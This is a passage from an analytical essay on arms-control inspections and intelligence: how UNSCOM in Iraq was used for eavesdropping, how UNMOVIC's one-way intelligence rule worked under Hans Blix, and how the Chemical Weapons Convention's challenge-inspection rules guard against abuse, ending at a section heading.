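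Ekéus told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that UN inspectors ran the programme. Asked whether the United States had run it, Ritter answered "Hell, no." Ekéus also said that inspectors had to sign a pledge never to reveal their findings to their own governments. Ritter said his team would "dump" anything that concerned Saddam's personal safety.

These promises were probably sincere, but they could not bind the foreign agencies that had the tapes. An analyst in Tel Aviv or Maryland had to listen to a conversation to learn that it was about bodyguards rather than missiles, and UNSCOM could not then make the analyst forget it. Ekéus seems to have understood this. He said he warned members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

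### Washington takes over, 1998

By the end of 1997, TIME reported, Butler and his colleagues feared that an Iraqi search would expose an inspector with a hidden recorder. The British were also tired of going through thousands of hours of conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. In March 1998 agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed receivers disguised as everyday objects. The receivers needed no operators to monitor the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, and send the traffic to it by satellite through a neighbouring country.

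American officials presented this as a safety measure. Ritter claimed that the Americans had pushed Britain and Israel out of the project and then "bullied their way in" with Butler's approval. Butler said it was completely false that he had handed the operation to the Americans. They may have wanted both to protect inspectors and to control the intelligence, since the danger was real and an automated system also gave the NSA everything it intercepted.

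UNSCOM got back much less from the United States than it had from Israel. Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the material, and the NSA sent partial transcripts. Some UNSCOM officials suspected the agency of working slowly to hide how good the system was. American officials insisted that they passed on everything relevant to disarmament. They acknowledged keeping other material, including some that might help destabilise Saddam's government, but said it had proved of little value. UNSCOM could not check any of this itself, and its staff grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and look at the raw intercepts.

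Ritter complained that the Americans had not once briefed the UN operation by the time he resigned in August. Officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because he had married a Russian and because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had passed secrets to Israel. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side admitted, because Ritter led the team working on Iraqi concealment, and cutting him off largely meant cutting off the people with the most use for the transcripts.

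Weiner reported that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's nonproliferation centre, defended the secrecy, telling Weiner that letting in the French, the Chinese and the Russians "would kill it". He was probably right that wider access would have destroyed the source. But the secrecy meant that UNSCOM's chairman answered to a Security Council most of whose members could not see the intelligence he was acting on.

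### Antennas in the camera equipment

UNSCOM also watched Iraqi factories through video cameras. In 1996 it installed new equipment that let cameras at distant sites transmit pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Washington Post report of 2 March 1999 about this equipment. According to the report, the American technicians who installed and ran it hid antennas inside that picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units in the field.

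American intelligence alone controlled this operation, which collected ordinary military communications. UNSCOM received nothing from it because, according to the Post's sources, UNSCOM did not know the antennas were there. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* added that at least two more of the technicians Washington had lent for the camera system were CIA employees.

The report relied on unnamed officials and on documents the public has not seen. The White House would not discuss whether it had withheld information from UNSCOM, and a spokesman maintained that everything the United States did was meant to support the inspectors. Army radio traffic might have mentioned a hidden missile, but if Washington was listening for that, it is hard to see why it would have concealed the antennas from the inspectors.

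Butler, Ekéus and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, all denied knowing about the operation. But in a 2002 interview, reported in Scoop's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, Ekéus described the Americans placing two people on his staff as experts, trying to plant listening devices, and setting up a centre for analysing information at the commission's headquarters. He said they wanted to know where Saddam was, which was outside the inspectors' remit. Ekéus seems to have noticed much of this at the time, though he may have pieced some of it together later.

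### How a search makes people talk

A well-hidden weapon is very hard to find if its guards say nothing about it. A surprise inspection forces them to either move the weapon or leave it in place and risk its discovery. Moving it takes trucks, which satellites can photograph, and orders, which radio receivers can pick up. Even if the inspectors find nothing, anyone watching or listening can learn where the trucks went and who gave the orders.

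The inspectors saw this happen before they had any scanners. A former inspector recalled in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that guards blocked an early nuclear team at the front of a military site while loaded trucks drove out the back. The team chased the trucks and came under fire, while aircraft and satellites tracked the convoy. *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) described inspectors waiting in a Baghdad hotel, barred from a site for three days, while an American satellite filmed Iraqis pulling dozens of giant discs from under the dunes.

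After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began deliberately using this reaction. *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie, 1998) calls the new approach "Shake the Tree". Gonsalves's opinion piece *Looking for the Devil* describes a 1997 unit whose job was to provoke concealment. Its vehicles carried ten hidden receivers, each tuned to its own frequency and connected to recorders in the inspectors' backpacks.

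Used this way, the technique served UNSCOM's mandate. The same steps can also reveal, for instance, where a president sleeps. In Iraq nobody could separate the two uses, because the guards who hid the weapons also protected Saddam and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. An inspector could take part in an honest search that also gave whoever kept the recordings information about the president's security.

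### Did Washington time the searches?

UNSCOM planned some searches with the Iraqi reaction in mind. The evidence that a government chose the time or place of a search for its own purposes is weaker, and most of it comes from Ritter. According to press accounts of his 1999 book, he and a senior CIA official organised some of the most intricate inspections. He also wrote that nine CIA officers were in Iraq with an inspection team during a failed coup in June 1996, and that they might have orchestrated the coup. The New York Times noted that he did not provide proof for all his claims.

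UNSCOM had its own reasons to be in Iraq that June. Buchanan lists three early inspections in 1996 aimed at Iraq's concealment system, including one at a building that Iraq called the Ministry of Irrigation, where UNSCOM expected to find a large store of documents. When Iraq blocked another search in July, Mylroie reports, some people wanted to call it off at once and report the refusal, hoping to win support for a military strike. Ekéus refused because he believed UNSCOM needed a genuine purpose for going to a site and had to be serious about getting in. Mylroie's account comes from an unnamed source, but it suggests that people were at least discussing staging an inspection to get a refusal.

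In 1998 Washington was mostly trying to prevent surprise searches. Gellman (1998), in *U.S. Fought Surprise Inspections*, reported that the Clinton administration had secretly intervened for months to discourage them because it did not want another crisis. In January it had asked Butler to withdraw Ritter from Baghdad and drop a planned search of the Special Security Organization's headquarters. Much of this happened while the NSA's receivers were running. The policy was odd if the main American aim was to frighten the guards into talking, although the diplomats who wanted calm may have had little contact with the people who ran the receivers.

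However, an eavesdropper can benefit from a search without having ordered it. In late June 1998 Butler sent senior aides to London and Washington to brief officials on two surprise raids, according to Iraq News (1998), although he had withheld the plans from most of his own staff. Anyone who knew the time and place of a raid could have been ready to listen when it came. The briefings created that opportunity, but no published evidence shows that the NSA used it.

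### From inspection folders to bombing targets

On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on Iraq. The official aim was to damage Iraq's ability to make forbidden weapons and to threaten its neighbours. In the Washington Post, the defence analyst William Arkin counted 100 targets, of which only 13 were weapons or missile facilities. Another 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret-police offices and the barracks of individual guard battalions. His account drew on the target list and on almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning.

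Arkin wrote that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, had insisted on bombing only sites that analysts could identify with great confidence. This ruled out most hidden weapons, which nobody had found, but not the offices and barracks that inspectors had spent three years studying in search of them.

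Arkin's claim is about inspection files and does not show how much the radio intercepts added. Lynch left open whether the intercepts had helped to choose targets, but noted that the strikes hit several of the organisations UNSCOM had been monitoring and the home of the official who ran the hiding system. Ritter had no doubt that UNSCOM's information had been used in the bombing. American officials conceded to TIME that the hidden receivers had recorded details useful for targeting, but described the help as moderate, given everything else the United States had aimed at Iraq. It seems very likely that the inspectors' work helped to choose the targets, and quite possible that the intercepts made only a small difference.

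According to Dawn, Ritter told Newsweek in 2002 that CIA and British intelligence officers had joined searches of Saddam's palaces to find out where Saddam lived and where he might shelter from bombs. If he was right, the searches posed the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, which Iraq had complained about for years.

### Iraq listens back

Iraq also spied on the inspectors. The fullest description is in an annex to the 2004 American report on Iraq's weapons. The annex, which is bound together with *The Quartet*, a study of Saddam's closest advisers, lists the branches of the Iraqi Intelligence Service that worked against the UN. One section monitored all international organisations in the country. Another directorate used wiretaps, microphones and hidden cameras at the Canal Hotel, the UN's headquarters in Baghdad. A signals directorate with more than 2,000 employees intercepted the inspectors'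 communications from 1995 to 1998. Iraqi escorts also carried interception equipment in their cars, so for part of this period the two sides must have been secretly recording each other while travelling in the same convoys.

These details come largely from captured documents and from captured officials, who often played down their own part. Duelfer, who directed the report, had been Butler's deputy, so he was describing people who had spied on him. He had given much the same account earlier in the Washington File (2002), an American government news service, saying that the Iraqis compiled profiles of the inspectors, tracked their travel long before they reached Iraq and collected intelligence on what they planned to inspect.

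In 1991 the inspectors often announced a site 24 hours ahead, so Iraq had time to empty it and put everything back afterwards, and had little need for spies. Advance warning became more valuable once the inspectors began making surprise visits. UN officials suspected that Iraqis assigned to the UN were reporting the inspectors' movements. A former Iraqi intelligence officer said his service also had orders to recruit UNSCOM staff, but he did not say whether it succeeded.

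Some accounts add that Kamel warned the inspectors in 1995 about an interpreter who was spying for Iraq. UNSCOM's record of the Amman meeting contains no such warning, and the only interpreter it mentions came from the Jordanian royal court. Kamel may have given the warning at another time, but the story remains unconfirmed.

Iraqi spying endangered sources as well as searches. If inspectors planned to visit a warehouse because an engineer had mentioned it, Iraqis who obtained the target list could empty the warehouse and look for the engineer. The inspectors would then find nothing and might conclude that the tip was false. UNSCOM responded by telling fewer of its own staff about its targets. Since it still told the British and American governments, inspectors from other countries might reasonably have wondered whose interests the secrecy served.

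### Who killed UNSCOM?

Iraq banned inspections in early August 1998 and ended the remaining monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left just before the December strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts that the spying stories appeared in the following weeks and came from sources in Annan's office.

Annan's position was unclear. According to the first reports, he had "convincing evidence" that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence. His spokesman then told reporters that Annan had no evidence of any kind, and pointed out that the commission answered to the Security Council (Lippman and Goshko 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). A day later, the same spokesman said that further press reports lent the allegations more credence (The Irish Times, *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*). American officials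 accused Annan's staff of leaking the story to get rid of Butler, whom Russia and China wanted gone. That may well have been the motive, but within two days American officials had confirmed much of the story.

Washington's denials were narrow. The State Department's spokesman said the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime", which did not rule out obtaining information as a by-product. Butler went further and said UNSCOM had neither spied nor helped others spy. Iraq's newly appointed ambassador, Salah al-Mokhtar, called on the Security Council to act and said the reports proved Iraq's grievances were justified.

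In Ritter's view, "the U.S. killed UNSCOM", and the bombing was the final blow. American officials blamed Iraq for having the same people guard its president and its illegal weapons. Oehler doubted that any inspectorate could disarm a country without occupying it.

The timing suggests that the revelations were not the main cause, because Iraq had stopped the inspections five months before the revelations appeared. Iraq had also learned after Kamel's defection that disclosing more led to harder inspections and did not end sanctions. Even without American eavesdropping, the commission would have wanted to search the offices of Saddam's guards, and he would have resisted. But Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying long before 1999, and its suspicions were partly correct. The published record does not establish how much those suspicions influenced the decisions of August and October.

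The spying probably did more damage afterwards, when the Security Council had to decide whether to send the inspectors back. Russia and China had already called the December strikes illegal, Arms Control Today reported, and both wanted Butler replaced. According to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), France wanted a system that did not rely on officials loaned by governments. All three had other reasons to want a softer approach. Iraq owed France and Russia large debts, for example, which it could repay only by selling oil. The revelations about spying gave all three countries an argument that Washington found hard to answer.

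Butler announced in February that he would leave in June. In March a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring serve only the Council's resolutions. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and they still wanted inspections at least as intrusive as before. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which would accept intelligence from governments but give none in return.

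## UNMOVIC: the one-way rule for intelligence

The rules for UNSCOM's successor began with the Amorim panel. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported the panel's judgement that most of Iraq's forbidden weapons programmes were gone. The panel proposed making the remaining search for weapons part of long-term monitoring. It also advised that "the substantive relationship with intelligence providers should be one-way only," as quoted by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Governments would share what they knew with the inspectors, who would not report back.

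This one-way rule later became closely associated with Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who had headed the IAEA until 1997 and took over the new inspectorate in March 2000. The panel had written the rule down a year before he arrived. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), the British investigation of the 2003 war, that he and his IAEA successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, had reached the same view while working on stronger rules for nuclear inspection. He said that a host country will not give inspectors the cooperation they need if it sees them as an extension of foreign intelligence.

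The resolution that created UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, required Iraq to give it immediate and unrestricted access to sites, records and people, as the United Nations (1999) announced on 17 December. Iraq refused to let it in. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* noted that Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, repeated the refusal in April 2000. Blix thought Iraq changed its mind mainly because of the American military build-up of 2002. The inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, so the rule was tested in practice for less than four months.

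### A UN payroll

Under Blix's organisational plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000), most staff would be UN employees, unlike at UNSCOM. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to seek or accept instructions from any government. An expert on a government's payroll could join only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. For inspections, UNMOVIC kept a roster of people it had trained and gave them short UN contracts when it called them up.

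UNMOVIC could afford this because it received 0.8 per cent of the money from Iraq's supervised oil sales. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that this money was a major reason for UNMOVIC's independence. At UNSCOM, he said, "with the inspectors came also intelligence". UNMOVIC also entered Iraq by a different route. UNSCOM teams had flown in through Bahrain, where they attended briefings at an American base before an inspection and debriefings afterwards. Blix's 2000 plan still included an office in Bahrain, but UNMOVIC ended up using Cyprus.

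The change lost the UN expertise on Iraq, since about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. When critics questioned the quality of his staff, Blix replied that everyone had more than a month of training, whereas some UNSCOM inspectors had gone to Iraq without ever having carried out an inspection. A UN contract also could not guarantee loyalty, since an inspector hired for a few months presumably still had a career at home to think about.

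### How a tip moved through UNMOVIC

Under Blix's plan, governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC only through Blix himself or through a small Office for Outside Information. The official who ran that office assessed each tip and decided whether inspectors could use it. This official worked administratively under the head of the information division but could share sensitive material only with Blix and people Blix named, so the division head might never see it.

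The plan does not specifically address the identity of sources. The official could know only what the government chose to disclose, and governments disclosed very little in the cases Blix has described.

One division analysed information and looked for additional sites. Another planned the inspections, and its head proposed the sites and timing, chose the team and gave it specific instructions. The plan allowed staff to restrict knowledge of sites, timing and the "data underlying inspections" to people who needed it, so an inspector could search a house without knowing that a foreign government had suggested the site.

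UNMOVIC deliberately split the work this way to depart from UNSCOM's practice, in which a small headquarters staff both planned the inspections and assessed the results. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* explains that the UNSCOM staff knew the sites first-hand but had little time to absorb information from outside. By rotating people between the two divisions, UNMOVIC meant to combine first-hand knowledge of the sites with enough time to study outside information. Its own review acknowledges that this had major shortcomings in practice.

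The plan does not specify when a team learned its destination. On the evening before an inspection, the chief inspector told the Iraqis when and from where the team would leave, so that an official escort, known as a minder, could come along. The chief inspector did not tell them where the team was going. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix said there had been a few exceptions, when the team needed equipment for a particular job. The Iraqis watched which way the cars turned as they left the Canal Hotel. Some teams drove around Baghdad first, which put sites all over the country on alert.

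Blix said he never saw a sign that the Iraqis knew a destination in advance, and he did not believe they had penetrated UNMOVIC. He may well have been right, but a leak would have been hard to detect. The usual sign is an empty building that should have been full, and because Iraq had no hidden stockpiles, most of the buildings would have been empty anyway. The minders could also give a few hours' warning by radioing ahead once the inspectors' direction was clear. Blix acknowledged that this was enough time to remove documents or vials, though not a missile programme.

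### About a hundred tips

Governments gave UNMOVIC little intelligence at first. Blix asked Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, for more. In PBS's *hans blix responding to iraq*, he said that a member state could help most by saying where Iraq kept its weapons. More tips arrived after the Security Council strengthened the inspectors' powers in November 2002, and by about January he had stopped complaining about the number.

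He told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC received about 100 suggestions of sites and had time to visit about 30. The Associated Press (2010), covering the same hearing, reported that he had earlier spoken of about three dozen. Both figures are round and from memory, so the difference probably means little. UNMOVIC carried out about 700 inspections at 500 sites, so on either figure intelligence agencies suggested only about one in fifteen of the sites it inspected.

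No visit turned up a weapon of mass destruction. In June 2003 Blix said that the inspectors had found something in only three cases, and PR Watch's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Weapons Inspectors* quotes him giving the same number to the BBC. One find was missile engines that Iraq had imported illegally, and he thought a British tip had led to them. Another British tip led to nuclear documents in a house. Iraq should have declared them, but they revealed nothing new. The inspectors made their best-known discovery, a batch of empty chemical warheads, without the help of intelligence, at a site Iraq had declared.

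British officials remembered a better record. Blix said that witnesses at the inquiry seemed proud of "four hits out of ten", but he dismissed those hits as fragments. Tips from all the agencies together had produced three finds, so the British were presumably counting something that Blix was not. A British intelligence officer may have seen an undeclared engine, found where a source had said it would be, as evidence that the source was reliable, while Blix was looking for weapons.

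Blix thought the empty sites should have made London and Washington doubt their informants. He said defectors often want a reward and tend to say what they think the interrogator wants to hear. On 20 February 2003 he told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that UNMOVIC's faith in intelligence had weakened, although he still thought Iraq might have something.

These results are weak evidence about whether the one-way rule deprived UNMOVIC of good tips. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2004, Blix argued that a few more months would have let inspectors visit every site the agencies suspected, and that they would have found no weapons because there were none. For the same reason, any tips that governments withheld would not have led to weapons. After the invasion, American teams could search the whole country without being bound by the UN rule, and they found no stockpiles either.

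### Claims without sources

The tip that most worried Blix was about anthrax. Rod Barton, an Australian inspector, showed him evidence that Iraq had kept some, and Blix found it very convincing. But the evidence relied partly on a CIA document that the Americans would not let UNMOVIC see, and Blix would still say only that the anthrax might exist. He later read that the Iraqis had destroyed it, buried the remains near one of Saddam's palaces, and been too frightened to admit this. He added that somebody should check the story.

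His refusal looks wise now, but if the anthrax had been real, he would have seemed to be ignoring good evidence over a dispute about paperwork. UNMOVIC could not tell whether it was real, because it could examine its own inspectors' part of the case but could only accept or set aside the CIA's part. Blix had the same trouble with the dossiers that Britain and the United States published in the autumn of 2002. He said they asserted that Iraq had the weapons without explaining how anyone knew or where the weapons were.

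The IAEA had more success with reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which several governments had relied on. Once the agency obtained a copy of the supposed contract, it took less than a day, by Blix's account, to conclude that the document was a forgery. Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the inquiry, objected that Britain's assessment had rested on other intelligence, and that the British had not had the forged papers when they made it. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the inspectors could not test the British claim by exposing the forgery. They would have needed the other intelligence too.

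A government with such material faces the disclosure dilemma, which compartmentalization inside UNMOVIC might have eased. Compartmentalization seems to have worked for site names, but there is little sign that it worked for evidence about sources.

### Washington's objections

Some officials in Washington distrusted UNMOVIC from the start. *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, a set of undated briefing points from the US Department of Defense, appears to date from around the end of 2001 or early 2002, because it mentions three years without inspectors. It describes UNMOVIC as short of expertise and "structured to reduce" American influence, with a chairman and staff chosen to suit Iraqi sensitivities and only one American among its leaders. It warns that the smaller American presence might inhibit the sharing of sensitive intelligence, because the US government was unwilling to share with an "untrustworthy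 organization". According to the briefing points, having less American, British and European influence would make UNMOVIC more acceptable internationally but less effective.

This complaint is more about control than about the one-way rule. Its writer wanted Americans inside the organisation, where they could see what happened to American secrets. The complaint has a point, even if one dislikes the motive, because a government that hands over a source's information and hears nothing back cannot tell whether anyone has handled it carelessly.

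By the autumn of 2002 the official line had softened. Luti (2002), in *NSC Papers on Providing Support to UNMOVIC*, circulated a draft letter to Blix in which the White House accepted his "determination to maintain the UN character" of the inspections and offered extensive help. The White House also suggested in the draft that he could get more staff through an existing arrangement for lending American military personnel to the UN. This would have at least partly restored the practice that UNMOVIC's founders had tried to end.

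Blix answered his critics that independence made inspections work better. Iraq had often turned UNSCOM away, but it never denied UNMOVIC access to a site. In The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs*, he suggested that the Iraqis had known that some UNSCOM inspectors reported military sites to their own governments, which could later bomb those sites. Iraq's response to American U-2 spy planes seems to support him. It resisted the flights until UNMOVIC proposed adding French and Russian aircraft and German drones, and then its objections faded.

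But an American army was also gathering on Iraq's border, and Blix himself gave it most of the credit for Iraq's growing cooperation. His evidence cannot separate the army's effect from that of the one-way rule. An Iraqi government that expected invasion might have cooperated with UNSCOM as well.

The British do not seem to have minded the rule, and Blix said he never heard them complain about it. They did have a complaint about how UNMOVIC used one tip. A witness told the inquiry that British information had pointed to a buried missile, but that a crowd had chased the inspectors away before they could investigate. Blix said this might be true, but that nobody had told him at the time. It is odd that nobody did, since his plan allowed for dialogue with governments about their tips and the British had good reason to want another attempt.

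### Scientists abroad

Washington also wanted UNMOVIC to take Iraqi scientists, with their families, out of the country for interviews. The Security Council had authorised this, and Blair pressed for it too. Blix doubted it would produce much, because a scientist with a dozen relatives abroad would still have others at home whom the regime could punish. He told his American television interviewer that Iraq would probably respond first by going to the scientist's workplace and destroying whatever was there.

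Blix also suspected that the Americans hoped some of the scientists would defect. If so, the inspectorate would have been delivering recruits to a foreign government, a far more serious breach of the one-way principle than returning a photograph or sharing a report. But the Americans may simply have thought that people tell the truth once the police can't reach them, as Blix's account of the deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz suggests. Blix thought he would eventually have had to give in.

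Inside Iraq, UNMOVIC managed fewer than ten interviews on its own terms, with no minder or tape recorder. Many scientists asked for a minder. They apparently wanted a witness who could tell the authorities that they had said nothing wrong, because they could not prove this themselves after a confidential interview.

### What governments learned anyway

At a public talk in March 2004, Blix stated the rule in strict terms, saying that agencies gave inspectors tips and understood "that there is no quid pro quo" (Bonnie Azab Powell, *Seeking the Truth*, 2004). Six years later he told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC had probably told governments what it found, or did not find, at the sites they had suggested. He said a rigid inspectorate would have made governments wait for its report to the Security Council, but he thought a little flexibility was reasonable.

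It probably was, because a government that never hears how its tips turned out cannot learn that an informant is unreliable. Blix thought inspectors and intelligence agencies should act as a check on each other in this way. But that feedback is also useful to a government that sent a tip as a probe or to provoke an inspection. UNMOVIC could hardly give feedback only to honest senders without first working out which ones were honest.

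The plan itself allowed information out by letting staff tell governments what "may be of particular interest", which would also reveal what the inspectors did not know. UNMOVIC received satellite and aerial pictures from the United States and France, so requesting pictures of a particular place would have shown the supplier where the inspectors were looking. UNMOVIC could partly avoid this by buying commercial images, which UNSCOM had not been able to do.

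Other information left UNMOVIC without authorization. Near the end of the inspections, an American official complained to Blix that UNMOVIC had not reported an Iraqi drone and a device for spreading chemical weapons. Blix's staff already knew about both and thought them insignificant. The official put photographs on the table and refused to say where they came from. Blix concluded that someone was leaking to the United States. He had also heard suspicions that his New York office was bugged, and said his only complaint was that the listeners could have paid more attention.

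In March 2003, UNMOVIC sent a long draft paper on unresolved disarmament questions to its College of Commissioners, a board of outside advisers, for review. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, and Colin Powell received it through the board's British and American members a day or two before the rest of the Security Council. Straw read it on the plane to New York and thought it revealed Iraqi obstruction, although Blix said it mostly described the 1990s. UNMOVIC had circulated the paper to help the British choose tasks that Iraq could complete quickly, but Blix said it was used instead to argue that inspections were useless.

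UN contracts and better locks might have stopped some of this, but they could not have hidden the inspections themselves. A government that names a warehouse can watch it by satellite, and if inspectors arrive two days later, it can guess that they took the tip seriously. It can also watch how the host reacts when they arrive, or listen to the guards, as the Americans had through UNSCOM. UNMOVIC's routine gave some cover, since a team might have visited the warehouse for its own reasons, and about 70 of the tips had led to no visit by the time the inspectors left. There would have been the least cover at a remote building on no other list, where an insider's tip is also most likely to be the only lead.

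## The Chemical Weapons Convention: rules against abusive inspection requests

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC inspected Iraq, a defeated country, on the orders of the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds 193 states to the same rules, and any of them can have inspectors sent into any other at short notice through a challenge inspection. Its negotiators therefore had to consider their own countries as both accuser and accused. They finished the text in 1992, before UNSCOM began eavesdropping, but they already knew the complaint that inspection is espionage and wrote much of the text on challenge inspections to answer it.

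### Filing a request

Only member states can request an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets them request one at any place that another member controls, solely to settle a question about compliance. An engineer who knows of a hidden nerve-agent plant cannot make such a request. The OPCW's permanent staff, known as the Secretariat, cannot either, because they cannot start any investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). An insider's tip therefore enters this procedure only if a government adopts it, and that government may have its own motives for doing so.

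Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists what the request must contain. The accuser must specify the accused state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the treaty provisions at issue, the nature of the suspected violation and any observer it wants to send. It must also supply "all appropriate information on the basis of which the concern has arisen", but Part X sets no standard of proof. The director-general checks that the request is complete and helps the accuser fix it if it is not.

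The director-general must send the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive, and Part X makes no provision for a second version with the evidence removed. An accuser therefore has to assume that anything it writes to persuade other members will soon be read by the accused state. The requirement to include "appropriate" information presumably lets the accuser leave out anything that would identify a source, though the request then looks weaker.

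The accusing state can withhold the exact location at first. Its initial request needs only the size and type of the site, and the coordinates can follow as long as the director-general receives them in time to give the 12 hours' notice. This precaution is useful because the request also goes straight to the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-state governing body, and the accused state may be a member. Sudan has a seat now, while the Council examines allegations that Sudan's army used chlorine in the war that began in 2023. According to *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026), other African states will fill the region's seats from May 2027. If a member state requested a challenge inspection of Sudan before then, Sudan's ambassador might hear of it well before the official notice, though perhaps without learning the site.

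### Twelve hours to stop it

The Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The inspection goes ahead if any 11 members fail to vote against it, even because they abstain or cannot be reached, so a powerful state with only a few allies cannot block a request.

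The Council's debate must not delay preparations for the inspection. Council members may have to vote without knowing which site the accuser has in mind, and few of them could check the evidence in half a day. They could probably stop an absurd request. A well-founded request with a bad motive would be much harder to stop, because it is neither frivolous nor outside the treaty, and whether it is abusive depends on intentions that the accuser will not disclose.

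### From notice to access

For a site that the host has never declared to the OPCW, Part X sets these limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The director-general acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| The accused state receives the request and the location | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
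| The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| The inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| The host's perimeter takes effect if the two sides still disagree | 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site |
| The inspectors get inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | After 84 hours |

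Including the 12 hours' notice, a host can keep inspectors out for up to 120 hours, or five days, after learning where they are going. Inspectors can enter most declared sites much sooner. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival, and the briefing there can last no more than three hours, so inspectors can enter within 39 hours of the notice. The slowest timetable therefore applies to undeclared sites, where inspectors depend most on tips.

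Several rules limit what a host can gain by stalling. The host can propose an alternative perimeter, but it must enclose the whole of the one the accuser requested, so the host can keep inspectors farther away but cannot send them to a different site. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits and take air, soil and effluent samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. They can check departing lorries, subject to the host's right to protect secrets. They cannot search people or private cars on the way out, so someone could carry out a notebook in a coat pocket. Chemical residues are harder to remove, so inspectors are probably more likely to find a production line than the papers that describe one.

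### Managed access

Suppose a government suspects a missile factory of filling some warheads with sarin, and the factory also holds unrelated secrets about guidance and fuel. Before letting the inspectors in, the host country may clear papers from the offices, log off the computers and cover the guidance equipment. It may also restrict sample analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. A full analysis of dust from the floor might reveal what fuel the missile burns, but the restricted one gives little more than a yes or no. The sensor that made the 1987 missile treaty possible worked on a similar principle.

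If the factory has 20 storage bunkers, the host can propose random selective access, which lets the inspectors choose a fixed number to enter. If they can enter five and four of the 20 contain forbidden shells, random picks have about a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of those four. If only one does, the chance is 25 per cent. The host keeps 15 bunkers closed but cannot know beforehand which five to clean out. The inspectors can improve their odds if a source has told them which bunker to open, but their choice then gives the host a hint about the source. They must also show the host an inspection plan listing the areas they want to enter.

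The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may restrict access to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If the host and the inspectors disagree about its reason for restricting access, the inspectors cannot force their way in. They can only report how much access they got and leave the other members to interpret it.

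### What the accuser can learn

No citizen of the accusing or accused state can join the inspection team. Inspectors may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the treaty, or keep unrelated material collected by mistake. These rules address the problem UNSCOM had with borrowed staff, although inspectors cannot forget what they have seen. In its revised confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2006) recognises that people acquire information just by being on a site, and that even their clothes can carry it away.

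The accuser's observer is an exception to this separation. The host can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. An admitted observer sees only what the host allows but may talk to their embassy throughout, and the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. Under the OPCW policy, the accusing state is responsible for the observer's discretion and must have penalties ready for a breach. A state that used its observer to collect intelligence would therefore be responsible for punishing the observer.

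Managed access also doesn't protect the host's communications from interception. In Iraq, the most valuable intelligence came from guards who talked by radio when inspectors approached. In a challenge inspection, the accusing state knows roughly when the host will receive notice, and may have up to five days to listen before inspectors enter the site.

Article IX offers a state an easier way than an inspection to probe what the OPCW knows. A member can ask the Council to help clarify a concern about another member, and the Council must provide "appropriate information in its possession". A state that wanted to learn what the OPCW knew about that state's activities could have a friendly government ask. It could also ask openly, because a member may ask the Council to clarify a concern about the member's own compliance, and the Council must respond with appropriate assistance. The Council can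 withhold sensitive files as not "appropriate", but its answer might still reveal whether it had heard of the matter.

### The penalty for abuse

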